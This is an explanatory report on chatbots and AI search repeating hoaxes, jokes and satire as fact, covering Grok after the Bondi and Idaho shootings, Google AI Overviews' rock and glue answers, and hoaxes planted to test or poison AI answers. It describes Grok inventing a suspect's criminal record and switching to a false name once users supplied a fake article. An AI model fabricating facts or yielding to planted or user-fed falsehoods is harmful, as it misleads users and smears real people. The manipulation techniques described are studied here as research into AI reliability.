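During the Sydney attack a bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of the attackers. A website called The Daily credited "Edward Crabtree", a 43-year-old IT professional who doesn't exist. The timing is unusually well documented. *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) gives the attack's start time from a police statement. The news site Indicator established roughly when al-Ahmed's name became public, and Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) records the times of the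 posts on X.

| Sydney time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 6:40 p.m. | The attack begins |
| About 6:45 p.m. | Al-Ahmed disarms a gunman |
| About 7:45 p.m. | Footage of him circulates on X |
| 9:46 p.m. | An X user posts the Crabtree article, the earliest known case |
| By about 11 p.m. | The television network 7News has named al-Ahmed, and experts have called The Daily a fake news site |
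| Monday, 12:20 a.m. | Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls the story AI-generated disinformation |
| 12:25 a.m. | Grok first names Crabtree in a reply |
| 4 a.m. | Grok is still naming Crabtree in some replies |

The article contained several clues that it was fake. It put the attack at 2:47 p.m. on Saturday, more than a day too early. It quoted Prime Minister Anthony Albanese praising Crabtree after a hospital visit that never took place, and it named a former New South Wales police commissioner as the current one. Its web address resembled that of The Daily Aus, a real news outlet, and had been registered on the day of the attack. EBU's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* adds that Marie-Laure Mathot of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF noticed that the supposed reporter's photograph changed every time the page reloaded.

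A language model could have caught some of these from the text alone. Any genuine report of the attack would have contradicted the article's day and time. The registration date and the changing photograph are stronger evidence of a fake site, but a model has to look beyond the text to find them.

Guerra and colleagues found that pages on brand-new websites didn't appear in AI answers when nobody had submitted the sites to Google. The Crabtree story avoided that obstacle because people shared it on X, and some gave it to Grok directly. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, describes an exchange with two users who disliked a viral post celebrating al-Ahmed. One asked for the hero's real name, and Grok correctly gave al-Ahmed's. When the other supplied the contents of the fake article, Grok changed its answer to Crabtree and added that he was in line for a bravery medal. Others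 tried the same thing with mixed success.

The wording of a question could also steer Grok toward the hoax. Startup Daily quotes a user who claimed that the hero was really Edward Crabtree and then asked Grok who Crabtree was. Good reporting on who had disarmed the gunman was available by that night. But the invented name was a data void, so a search for it would have found mainly the fake article and posts repeating it. A safer system would also search for the event and find that news organizations had named somebody else.

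The Bondi case is harder to excuse than the Kirk case because 7News had named al-Ahmed well over an hour before Grok's first false reply, while no correct name for Kirk's killer was available when Grok named Mallinson.

Over the next hour or so, Grok told several users that Crabtree was the hero. Its replies then began to switch between the two names, and later some called the Crabtree story "AI-generated fake news" from a new website. Others still repeated the story, and Grok mentioned Crabtree to someone who was asking about making a children's book. When Information Age later asked who had tackled the gunman, Grok named al-Ahmed and explained where the false name came from. Grok could evidently answer one user correctly and still mislead the next, perhaps because it writes each reply from a different thread and a fresh search.

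Grok also answers much faster than people can correct a post. *Fact-check? True!* (2026) studied 29,294 posts that X users had asked Grok to check, and found that it typically replied in 59 seconds. About 84% of the posts never received a Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate. When X displayed a note, it typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. The Bondi hoax had more volunteers writing notes than most. Indicator found 358 notes about al-Ahmed or Crabtree from December 14 to 16, and on the day of the attack more than 11% of all new notes were about al-Ahmed.

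Grok's replies may not have done much to spread the hoax, since the reporter in Startup Daily thought they hadn't circulated very far and that people mostly used Grok to support what they already believed. People also made similar mistakes without using Grok. Australian Financial Review's *The 5 fake Bondi attack stories spread by AI and social media* (2025) notes that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, first told journalists that the hero was Jewish. Some established news outlets also linked the attack to an innocent man who shared a suspect's name.

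### Misreadings of genuine footage

Grok also misidentified real pictures from Bondi. It described the video of al-Ahmed and the gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree in a parking lot, and added that the clip "may be staged". AFP found that Grok had mistaken a photograph of al-Ahmed for one of an Israeli hostage held by Hamas. Grok labeled another scene from the attack as Cyclone Alfred, a storm from earlier that year, and acknowledged the mistake only after a user asked it to look again.

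Grok also reinforced a conspiracy theory that a survivor photographed with blood on his face was an actor. Some users making this claim shared a Grok reply that called the authentic picture "staged" or "fake". AFP asked xAI about Grok's errors and received an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

AI systems have also described fake pictures as real. After a stabbing on a train at Huntingdon, England, in November 2025, a fake image of the scene circulated online. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews* reports that Grok called it a genuine photo. One of Google's AI answers linked to a BBC News story that didn't contain the image. Others said the image was a still from a television drama or a scene from a police training exercise.

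The palm tree reply was wrong about what the video showed, which is a more basic error than missing a hoax or a joke. Training a model on satirical articles probably wouldn't prevent this kind of error. The model would need to understand video better or find a news organization that had already verified the clip.

### Copying a hoax and inventing one

The names Mallinson and Crabtree came from people who had posted false stories. In an earlier case, the false story seems to have started with Grok. On June 29, 2025, a gunman in Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, killed two firefighters and injured another. Authorities found the suspect, 20-year-old Wess Roley, dead at the scene. The next day an X user posted screenshots of a Grok reply about Roley's past. According to the reply, he was arrested in 2024 for attacking a woman with a knife, was charged with a felony, pleaded guilty to a lesser offense, and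 was ordered to stay away from his family.

Tuquero (2025), in *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley*, found no court case or news report to support Grok's claims about Roley. A national check turned up no adult criminal record. The local sheriff knew of five minor contacts with police, involving trespassing and welfare checks, and said relatives had not requested any of the welfare checks. One post repeating Grok's claims still received 1.8 million views.

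A system needs one safeguard against copying hoaxes and another against inventing facts. A filter that removed hoax pages before they reached Grok could have stopped the Crabtree story, but it would not have helped in the Idaho case, where there was apparently no hoax page to remove. A rule that every factual claim must match a passage in a source would have blocked the invented criminal record. It would still have allowed the Crabtree story, because the fake article supported nearly all of Grok's claims about him.

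Some answers mix copied and invented details. Grok copied Mallinson's name but apparently invented two of the three news organizations it credited. The Idaho reply may also have distorted a fact. According to divorce records from 2015, Roley's father had been under an order to stay away from Roley and his mother. Grok could have turned that into an order against Roley himself, although nobody has shown that it did.

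Later summaries can blur the difference between inventing a false claim and repeating one from a fake article. The AI Incident Database's *Grok AI Reportedly Generated Fabricated Civilian Hero Identity During Bondi Beach Shooting* uses "generated" in its title, although its description mentions the fake article. A developer who read only the title might try to make Grok less inventive, when the more urgent problem in this case was that it relied on that article.

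Chatbots can also invent details in images, sometimes because a user asks for something that no system could know. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) found that people had used Grok to "unmask" the immigration agent in the January 2026 Minneapolis shooting, and Grok had invented a face. During the search for Kirk's killer, Grok altered the FBI's photographs to "enhance" them. A Utah sheriff's office reposted one of these images, then warned that AI had apparently distorted the clothing and face. A model trained to spot hoaxes could still fulfill such a request, because the original photograph is real and the person asking may be sincere.

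### Has a chatbot ever named Sam Hyde?

There is no known case of a chatbot naming Sam Hyde as a shooter. Abels and colleagues recorded that posts blaming Hyde and posts blaming Mallinson circulated on the same day after the Kirk shooting, so a chatbot could have repeated either name. The Grok replies quoted by reporters named Mallinson.

Something similar may have happened after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when jokes about "Samantha Hydella" were going around. The Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk Wants His AI Bot to Deliver the News* (2024) reported that a Grok news summary had named the wrong shooter and described him as a member of antifa. The newspaper didn't print the name, but the description fits "Mark Violets", a supposed antifa member whose name drew 10.94 million views on X. ISD, which studies extremism and disinformation, found no mention of that name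 on social media before the shooting.

One explanation is that Hyde's fame helps chatbots avoid repeating the joke. At least six fact-checking organizations have debunked claims about him, so a model's training data and a quick search are both likely to contain warnings, which would not exist for a new name. If this is right, models already handle frequently reused hoax names fairly well, and the list of hoax names discussed earlier would add little.

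But the missing cases could have other causes. The Mallinson claim looked like a news report and named a plausible stranger, so more people may have asked Grok about it. Many users who see Hyde's name already know the joke and have no reason to ask. Reporters may also find a falsely accused retiree more newsworthy than another Hyde post. A chatbot could also have named Hyde in a reply that nobody saved.

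The absence of reports is even weaker evidence about how chatbots handle variants such as "Samuel Haider" or "Samden Hindenburg". A search for an unfamiliar spelling might not find the fact checks about Hyde, especially in the first hour. To learn whether familiarity helps, researchers would need to ask the same chatbots about a stock name, a variant and a new name after the same attack, and record both correct and incorrect answers.

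### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports rarely record correct answers, so they can't provide an error rate. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts asking Grok for a reply in the last week of August 2025. Grok answered about 62% of such requests between mid-August and mid-November. At that rate, it would have posted around 4.4 million replies that week. CBS News found 22 false replies about the suspect's identity or Kirk's survival, but nobody knows how many replies Grok posted on those questions in total. The lack of similar totals for Google makes it impossible to check the company's statement that the "vast majority" of searches about the shooting returned accurate answers.

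Reporters also tend to choose striking failures, because a chatbot that calls a murder a comedy sketch makes a better story than one that correctly says the police haven't named anyone. Outlets often cover the same reply, too. AFP, EBU and Indicator all describe the palm tree answer, so anyone counting articles would count that mistake three times.

Deleted posts are another problem. After 48 hours, Mei and colleagues could no longer retrieve 15% of the Grok replies in their sample. In most of the cases they checked, the user's question had disappeared as well. Futurism reported that Grok's replies about Mallinson seemed to be gone within a day, while some replies claiming Kirk was alive were still up. The post that prompted Grok's first known reply about Crabtree has also disappeared, so readers can no longer check whether the user had supplied the false story.

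The number of false replies is a poor measure of how many people they misled. Half of the replies that Mei and colleagues studied had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. But as the Idaho screenshots show, an answer can reach a wider audience when people repost it, and the original reply's view count wouldn't include that audience.

Incident databases can preserve parts of a hoax. The AI Incident Database's *Multiple Generative AI Systems Reportedly Amplify False Information* describes Mallinson as a "Utah Democrat", which was one of the false claims about him. The entry relies on a single report, in which NewsGuard correctly identified him as a retired banker living in Toronto. An AI system that treated the database as a trusted source could repeat the mistake.

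Most of the evidence concerns Grok, which replies in public and draws on posts from X, where many of these rumors spread. A false answer in a private ChatGPT or Gemini conversation usually becomes public only if the user shares it. These incidents therefore aren't enough to conclude that Grok was less accurate than its competitors, which would require asking each chatbot the same questions. The Kirk, Bondi and Idaho incidents also date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about newer models.

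## Jokes that AI systems reported as news or advice

In spring 2024, Grok and Google's AI Overviews presented a series of jokes as news stories and household advice. Most of the jokers weren't trying to fool anybody, unlike the people who posted false names after shootings, and some had written their jokes years before either product existed. xAI and Google have since replaced the models involved, but these errors are unusually easy to study because reporters found the original joke in nearly every case.

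### Grok's trending stories

In April 2024, X showed paying users a page of trending news written by Grok. According to Gizmodo Australia, Grok used the latest posts on X to write a headline and a one-paragraph explanation for each story.

On April 16, Klay Thompson of the Golden State Warriors missed all 10 of his shots in a loss that ended the team's season. In basketball, a "brick" is a shot that hits the rim and stays out, so fans joked about Thompson's bricks. Grok produced a headline accusing him of a "Bizarre Brick-Vandalism Spree" in Sacramento, where the game took place. Engadget's *X’s AI bot is so dumb it can’t tell the difference* reported that the story was at one point fifth on the trending list.

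Grok probably had a text to work from that was more misleading than the slang alone, which Engadget and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1183* (2025) both blame. Downer (2024), in *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab Thinks Warriors Player Klay Thompson Went On Literal*, reproduces a joke that many fans copied and posted as their own. The narrator says that somebody vandalized the house with bricks, that a window is gone and that the sheriff came quickly. When the police ask who did it, the narrator names Klay Thompson. Until that last line, the joke could be a genuine account of a crime. A model that knew the slang would still have had to connect a broken window with a basketball score.

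The joke accounts for much of Grok's story. The "authorities" investigating the damage are presumably the sheriff, and the "several individuals" whose houses had been hit are presumably fans who had each posted a copy. The line about no injuries may come from the joke's opening, "I am ok". The full text quoted by Axelrod (2024) also includes details with no source in the joke, namely that the community was shaken, that the motive was unclear and that Thompson had not yet issued a statement. These stock phrases of crime reporting made the joke sound like something a journalist had looked into.

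Fine print under the story told users to verify Grok's output. Engadget noted that basketball fans responded by sarcastically confirming the story, which gave Grok more false posts to read. Downer found that the story kept spreading even though many posts pointed out the mistake.

Eight days before the game, a solar eclipse crossed North America. Grok's headline was "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled", and its story said that scientific authorities had offered no explanation. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok Creates Bizarre Fake News About the Solar Eclipse* links the story to posts by people pretending not to know where the sun had gone, including the comedian Michael Ian Black. Astronomers had predicted the eclipse long before, so one search outside X would have found the explanation.

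Three days before the eclipse, an earthquake shook New York, and X users joked that Mayor Eric Adams would send police into the subway to catch the earthquake. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) describes a version in which the officers would shoot it before it could happen again. Grok reported the joke as news under the headline "Adams vs. Earthquake: 50,000 Cops in Subway Shutdown", according to Windows Report's *Elon Musk's Grok AI does more harm than good*.

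The police really did respond to the earthquake, although Windows Report found the humor obvious, as most people would. City of New York's *Transcript* (2024) of a press conference quotes a deputy mayor saying that the department had sent out drones for inspections. A model that rejected any claim of police responding to an earthquake would have rejected the joke, but also a true report.

Grok's trending page also announced an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv that had not happened. The Decoder thought the story came from speculation by X users, which would make it a rumor rather than a joke. Teaching Grok to recognize humor would have fixed only part of the problem, because it was also writing news from unconfirmed posts.

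### Rocks, glue and a volcano

Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and users soon asked how many rocks they should eat. In the answer quoted by Gruber (2024), Google said that geologists at UC Berkeley recommend eating at least one small rock a day for the vitamins and minerals. Google had evidently also found a sensible warning that eating pebbles regularly is a bad idea because they can get stuck in the large intestine, but it presented this as a minority view, introduced with "some say."

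The geologists came from a 2021 article in The Onion, an American satirical publication. But as Defector's *Google’s Got Nothing But Wrong Answers* points out, Google cited ResFrac, a company that makes software for simulating hydraulic fracturing. ResFrac had reposted the article's first paragraph because The Onion's photograph showed one of the company's advisers. The original text of ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) has no satire label, only a link to the full article. However, the supposed expert suggests hiding rocks in ice cream, and the paragraph ends with people going to the hospital after trying to eat boulders. Google's answer included neither of these absurd details.

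Google also repeated an older Onion joke as fact. When somebody asked what color highlighters the CIA uses, it answered "black", according to The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion*. The joke depends on picturing spies blacking out documents, and the one-word answer gives readers no hint of that.

A user searched for help with cheese that wouldn't stick to pizza, and Google suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* identified the likely source as an 11-year-old Reddit comment. The commenter promised that the glue would add "a little unique flavor" and recommended a brand of school glue.

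The comment had only eight upvotes, according to downes.ca, but its thread was titled "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily". That title nearly repeats the search, which probably explains how Google found the thread. It doesn't explain why Google chose that comment over the top reply, which Futurism quoted as "Too much sauce, bro". 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith*, named after the comment's author, mocked Google for paying Reddit that much each year and getting this comment in return.

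Google also picked up a 2022 story from The Needling, a Seattle satire site, in which geologists promised that Mount Rainier would not erupt in the reader's lifetime, "with Possible Exception of Very End". GeekWire reports that the story appeared for a few days in AI Overviews about an eruption. The article doesn't quote the overviews, so it isn't clear whether they included the exception. Without it, the joke becomes false reassurance about a volcano, which readers are much more likely to believe than advice to eat rocks.

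The Needling's founder, Alexa Vaughn, noticed a similar problem on Facebook. An AI summary of the comments under one of The Needling's stories described some readers as "skeptical about the report's claims". The AI apparently hadn't recognized that the story was a joke.

### Google's explanation and fixes

In a blog post at the end of May 2024, Google said that AI Overviews generally didn't invent things. It attributed most errors to misread queries, misread nuances of language or a lack of good information. It said that practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, and that ResFrac's website was one of the only ones to address the question. It blamed the glue answer on "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums.

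Google warned that many of the screenshots were fake, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking during pregnancy. But the rock advice was real. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* describes running the search and getting a recommendation to eat one to three rocks a day.

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes. Its systems would better detect nonsensical questions, which shouldn't receive an overview, and would use less satire and humor. They would also rely less on user-generated content where it could lead to misleading advice. Google restricted overviews for types of question where they had not proved helpful, and tightened its rules for health questions. It said it already aimed not to show overviews for hard news, though overviews about the Kirk shooting still appeared in September 2025.

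Google also reported finding policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited answers, so it is little help in estimating how often the overviews were wrong.

The rock advice soon disappeared. By June 12, reporters at Fortune (2024) who searched for pizza, cheese and glue got no overview. Withholding an answer keeps the system from presenting a joke as true, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at recognizing jokes.

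### Does the explanation fit?

Google attributed the errors to a data void and misread language. A third possible cause is that information about who published the joke was lost. Neither Google nor X released the text that its model received, so the table below is inferred from the jokes and the answers.

| Joke | Little reliable material? | Publisher cue lost? | Figurative language? |
|---|---|---|---|
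| Thompson's bricks | Only on the "vandalism" | Partly | Yes |
| The baffled experts | No | Probably not | No |
| Police against the earthquake | No | Unclear | Arguably |
| Eating rocks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Glue on pizza | No | Partly | No |
| Mount Rainier | No | Apparently not | No |

The data void explains the rock answer well, since serious writers rarely discuss how many rocks to eat. It doesn't explain the glue answer. Platformer argues that cheese sliding off pizza is a common problem that Google's older search results handled well, and the thread Google used also contained a sensible reply. Nor does it explain the errors about eclipses, earthquakes and Mount Rainier, which all have extensive reliable coverage. The Thompson case is in between. Reporters had covered the game thoroughly, but none had written about a vandalism spree because there hadn't been one. The same gap exists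 for any invented event, so looking for a police statement, as with the false names, would have raised doubts here too.

Losing the original publisher's name also mattered most in the rock case. ResFrac, a fracking software company, looks like a reasonable authority on geology, and its copy of the Onion article didn't say that the text was satire. Platformer suggested that Google could fix much of the problem by removing The Onion from its news sources, but that would have left ResFrac's copy in place. The Mount Rainier story came from The Needling, which calls itself "Seattle's Only Real Fake News". If Google took the story directly from that site, it had a clear label available and didn't use it, and a list of satire sites would have caught the joke.

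Only the Thompson story clearly involves figurative language, and even there the copied post described an actual broken window. Most of the other jokes use words in their ordinary sense. The Reddit user who suggested glue meant actual glue, but didn't expect anyone to follow the advice. Recognizing the joke required knowing that people don't eat glue, or noticing that nobody else in the thread recommended it. A dictionary of slang wouldn't help with either.

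A later case suggests that a data void makes mistakes more likely but not inevitable. In 2017 a neuroscience writer known as Neuroskeptic invented "Kyloren syndrome" for a parody paper meant to expose flaws in scientific publishing. Seven years later, Google's AI Overview described it as a real condition that mothers pass to their children, and cited the paper. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents fake 'Kyloren syndrome' as real medical condition* also reports how two other products handled the topic. ChatGPT's search identified the source as a parody, and Perplexity didn't cite it. One question isn't enough to rank the three products, but ChatGPT's answer shows that a system could recognize this joke even with almost no serious material to contradict it.

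### The same products since then

Google's fixes didn't stop AI Overviews from answering nonsensical questions. In 2025 a user asked for the meaning of "you can't lick a badger twice", which isn't a real idiom, and Google answered that it meant you can't trick someone a second time. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* notes that not every made-up phrase got such an explanation.

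AI Overviews were still presenting fiction as fact in June 2026. In *Google’s AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities*, Harrison Dupré describes at least 20 overviews that presented entries from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror project written in the style of secret research files, as real. One overview described the head of a dead man, identified by DNA and dental records, that crawls across the seafloor like a crab. Google's overview of another entry, about a toaster that makes people refer to it in the first person, began, "Hello, I am SCP-426".

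The SCP site carries a prominent notice that its entries are fiction. Many people who search for an entry by number are fans who want a plot summary and don't need the notice. But a child who had seen a frightening clip might be asking because they didn't know whether it was real. An answer that included a phrase such as "a fictional creature" would serve both.

Google may have fixed part of the problem. The Next Web's *Google’s AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) reports that some answers included the word "fictional" when another outlet repeated the searches. WinBuzzer's *Google AI Overviews State Some Fiction-Content as Facts* (2026) reports that Google's separate AI Mode, a chat-style search tool, correctly labeled the crawling head as fictional.

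The AI company Oumi ran 4,326 searches for The New York Times and found that the overviews' accuracy on plain factual questions rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, as reported in Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*. Google called the benchmark flawed and unlike what people search for. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model can recognize a joke.

Over the same months, the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) covers a separate analysis, which found that the cited sources didn't support one in nine claims. Google had said in 2024 that it built the overviews to show only information backed up by top results. But better support from sources wouldn't have prevented the rock answer, which followed its source closely.

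User-generated content also remains common. Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026) reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most-cited sources in Oumi's analysis. That doesn't necessarily break Google's promise, which covered only content that could lead to misleading advice.

Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2025 that X was still publishing Grok's summaries of popular posts as trending stories, and that the feature had promoted false stories. There is no known test of how the feature handled jokes in 2026.

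Grok's replies to users offer a little more evidence. In May 2025, Gizmodo asked Grok whether a famous post by the humorist Dril, which lists $3,600 for candles in a household budget, was true. Grok correctly called it satire and guessed that the question was a test. But people had been sharing and discussing that post for years, and the question raised the possibility that it was false. The Thompson joke was only hours old, and Grok had to determine whether there was any news to report without a question that raised doubt.

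## Hoaxes planted to test or embarrass AI systems

After Grok accused Klay Thompson of vandalism, reporters had to work backward to find the joke behind the headline. Tracing the source is much easier with a planted hoax, which somebody publishes to see whether AI systems will repeat it. The author knows which details are false, when they went online and what clues a careful reader could have noticed. If a chatbot repeats an invented name or detail, it has almost certainly drawn on the hoax or a copy of it. In the Idaho case, by contrast, reporters could only infer that Grok had made up the suspect's criminal record, because nobody can prove that no such story was ever online.

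A planted hoax can show that a failure is possible and roughly how soon it happens, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens. Pranksters who want to embarrass a company can stop at the first bad answer, and failed pranks rarely make the news.

People were playing such tricks on search engines and chatbots long before companies combined the two. In Google bombing, many websites link to one page using the same words, so the page rises in the results for those words. In 2003 bloggers used this to make George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure". Google changed its software in 2007 to stop most of these pranks. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and picked up language from them. Users, some of them from 4chan, got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a "coordinated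 attack".

Pranksters can manipulate a chatbot that searches the web through both search rankings, as in Google bombing, and the wording of its answers, as with Tay. A prankster's page can rise in the results and then supply the wording of the answer, whereas each of the earlier pranks could affect only one of the two.

### Glorbo

In July 2023, a player of the online game World of Warcraft noticed that a gaming blog called The Portal seemed to be turning Reddit discussions into articles. The player wrote an excited Reddit post about Glorbo, a made-up new feature of the game. Engadget's *Redditors troll an AI content farm into covering a fake 'WoW' feature* (2023) reports that other Reddit users and some developers at Blizzard, which makes the game, played along. By July 20, The Portal had published an article about Glorbo, apparently written by AI.

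The article quoted the player as hoping that "major bot operated news websites" would cover the feature, but it still presented Glorbo as real. In most of the cases so far, a clue might have disappeared before the text reached the model. Here the software had the clue and copied it into its own article.

The Portal later added "(Satire)" to the headline and then deleted the article, so a person was probably involved by that point. It also published and removed a story based on another Reddit joke, about the game taking away players' keys.

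Engadget's report doesn't mention anyone asking a chatbot about Glorbo, but a chatbot might later find a copy like The Portal's article, which had a news headline and left out the joking replies. The Blizzard developers also made the hoax harder to check. One post on Twitter fondly recalled starting work on Glorbo almost 15 years earlier. A system that looked for confirmation from the game's developers would have found some, but no official announcement.

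### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students where language models get their information. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted a case that "leaves breadcrumbs throughout the whole system". Her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition whose symptoms were sore eyes and discolored eyelids, supposedly caused by blue light from screens.

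The team began with blog posts on Medium in March 2024. It then uploaded two fake papers to a preprint server, a site where scientists share work that other experts haven't reviewed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), credited to the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, appeared there on April 26. The second paper followed in early May.

The papers were full of clues that they were fake, including the sentence "This entire paper is made up". Osmanovic Thunström says that Google Translate renders the lead author's name as "the Lying Loser". The author's university and its city don't exist. The papers include thanks to colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise and list funding from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. The disease's name was also a clue, since doctors use "mania" for psychiatric conditions, not eye problems.

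Chatbots were soon discussing the disease anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". According to NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition*, Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light the same day. Perplexity said it affected one person in 90,000, and ChatGPT told users which symptoms to watch for. None of these accounts mentions a chatbot that rejected the disease at that stage.

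The chatbots' earliest answers about the fake disease may have come from blog posts, before the papers containing the open admission of fakery were online. Tangermann writes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the chatbots picked up the disease within weeks of the fake studies. But the first study went online only on April 26, so unless Copilot and Gemini gave their April answers in the last few days of the month, they must have relied on the blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström had expected the blogs to be too few to matter and was surprised that the chatbots picked them up immediately. This timing makes it less certain that the chatbots ignored the admission, which is the usual moral of the story.

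The speed also suggests that the chatbots found the word through live search. Developers usually finish collecting training data months before they release a model, so a word coined in March could hardly have reached a chatbot through training by April. Models released since then may well have learned it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around that archive.

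Some of the answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, a term for which there was a data void. Osmanovic Thunström also tried describing symptoms without the name. The chatbots started with conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned screens and blue light. Few patients would get that far, but those who did would have learned the name of a fake disease from the chatbot, with no earlier joke or rumor to make them suspicious.

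The hoax also entered the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, cited one of the fake preprints. Osmanovic Thunström says the paper described bixonimania as an emerging condition, and she believes the mention in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to treat it as real.

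The journal, Cureus, retracted the paper on March 30, 2026, after the science journal Nature asked about it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and adds that the authors disagree with it. Nature published its report on the experiment on April 7, and the preprint server withdrew the first fake paper three days later.

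### The hot-dog championship

Early in 2026, the search specialist Lily Ray told Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, that companies were changing AI answers just by publishing blog posts. He tried it with a page on his own website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first for eating 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that never took place. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had given permission.

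Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes Gemini copying the page almost word for word, in its app and in AI Overviews. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled.

The hot dog championship page had far fewer clues than the bixonimania papers. Eating seven and a half hot dogs is plausible, and Gizmodo notes that the number is modest for a professional. The warning signs were that a man had ranked himself first on his own website and that no other site had reported the championship. The hoax therefore mostly tested how chatbots judge sources, and a model that was very good at recognizing satire could still have failed it.

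After Germain revealed the trick, Gizmodo repeated the question. Google's AI Overview now answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT replied that it had no data and offered a hypothetical ranking led by the journalist Kara Swisher. But The Donut reported on February 24 that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. Both reports may be right, since Google's answers can change with the wording of a search or from day to day.

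### The rabies story

Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum that opened in January 2026, try to embarrass AI companies by posting absurd claims that they hope AI systems will absorb. One headline claimed that US regulators had classified vanilla soy lattes as three-bean soup, and a favorite joke was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. The forum describes its contents as "Accurate, Verified and Trusted Information". It had 45,000 members in June, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, and 46,000 in August, according to Gray (2026) in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*.

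On June 7 a website called WKNA49 published a story claiming that President Trump had also died of rabies. In the passage Tom's Guide quotes, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had advised Trump that a bite from Vance would give him something like "superpowers". The story also called Trump the "former president" while he was still in office. Tom's Guide describes WKNA49 as an official news channel, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) calls its article false. Neither source establishes whether the site fell for the joke or was in on it. Its name resembles that of an American television station, which may have made the story more credible, just as resemblance to a real news outlet may have helped the site that invented Edward Crabtree.

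By June 25, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature, Search Assist, was showing users the false claim that Trump had died on June 7. A published screenshot shows its answer to the search "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes that he was dead. The answer mentioned Kennedy's medical advice and cited WKNA49 and ABC News. The ABC report was unrelated, but citing it made a single hoax article look like two sources.

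Reporters write about Trump constantly, but none had covered a rabies infection that never happened, so this search found no news coverage of it, as with Thompson's supposed vandalism spree. A search for what Trump had done that week would have settled the question. The missing coverage was also strong evidence against the claim, because every major news outlet would have reported a president's death. Sparse coverage would have been weaker evidence against bixonimania, since a real rare disease may also have only a couple of papers about it.

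DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", fixed the answer and promised updates. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blames both the pranksters' campaign and an AI that made up connections between its sources. The company's AI tools use five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and it's unclear which one generated the answer.

Mirchandani (2026), in *Everything is not okay with DuckDuckGo and its AI*, presents the case as an example of coordinated misinformation. The Vance joke was a coordinated prank, but the coordination may not have fooled the system. Tom's Guide says the answer drew on Reddit, yet the two sources the answer cited were WKNA49 and ABC News. One article that looked like news may have been enough to fool the system, as one page was enough for Germain. If so, software that detects groups acting together could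 have flagged the forum and still let the article through.

### Why some systems didn't repeat a hoax

| Hoax | Published | First known repetition | Repeated by | Did a clue reach the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glorbo | July 2023 | By July 20, 2023 | The Portal | Yes, the article quoted it |
| Bixonimania | March to May 2024 | April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, ChatGPT | Unclear |
| Hot-dog championship | February 2026 | Within 24 hours | Gemini, AI Overviews, ChatGPT | The page had few clues |
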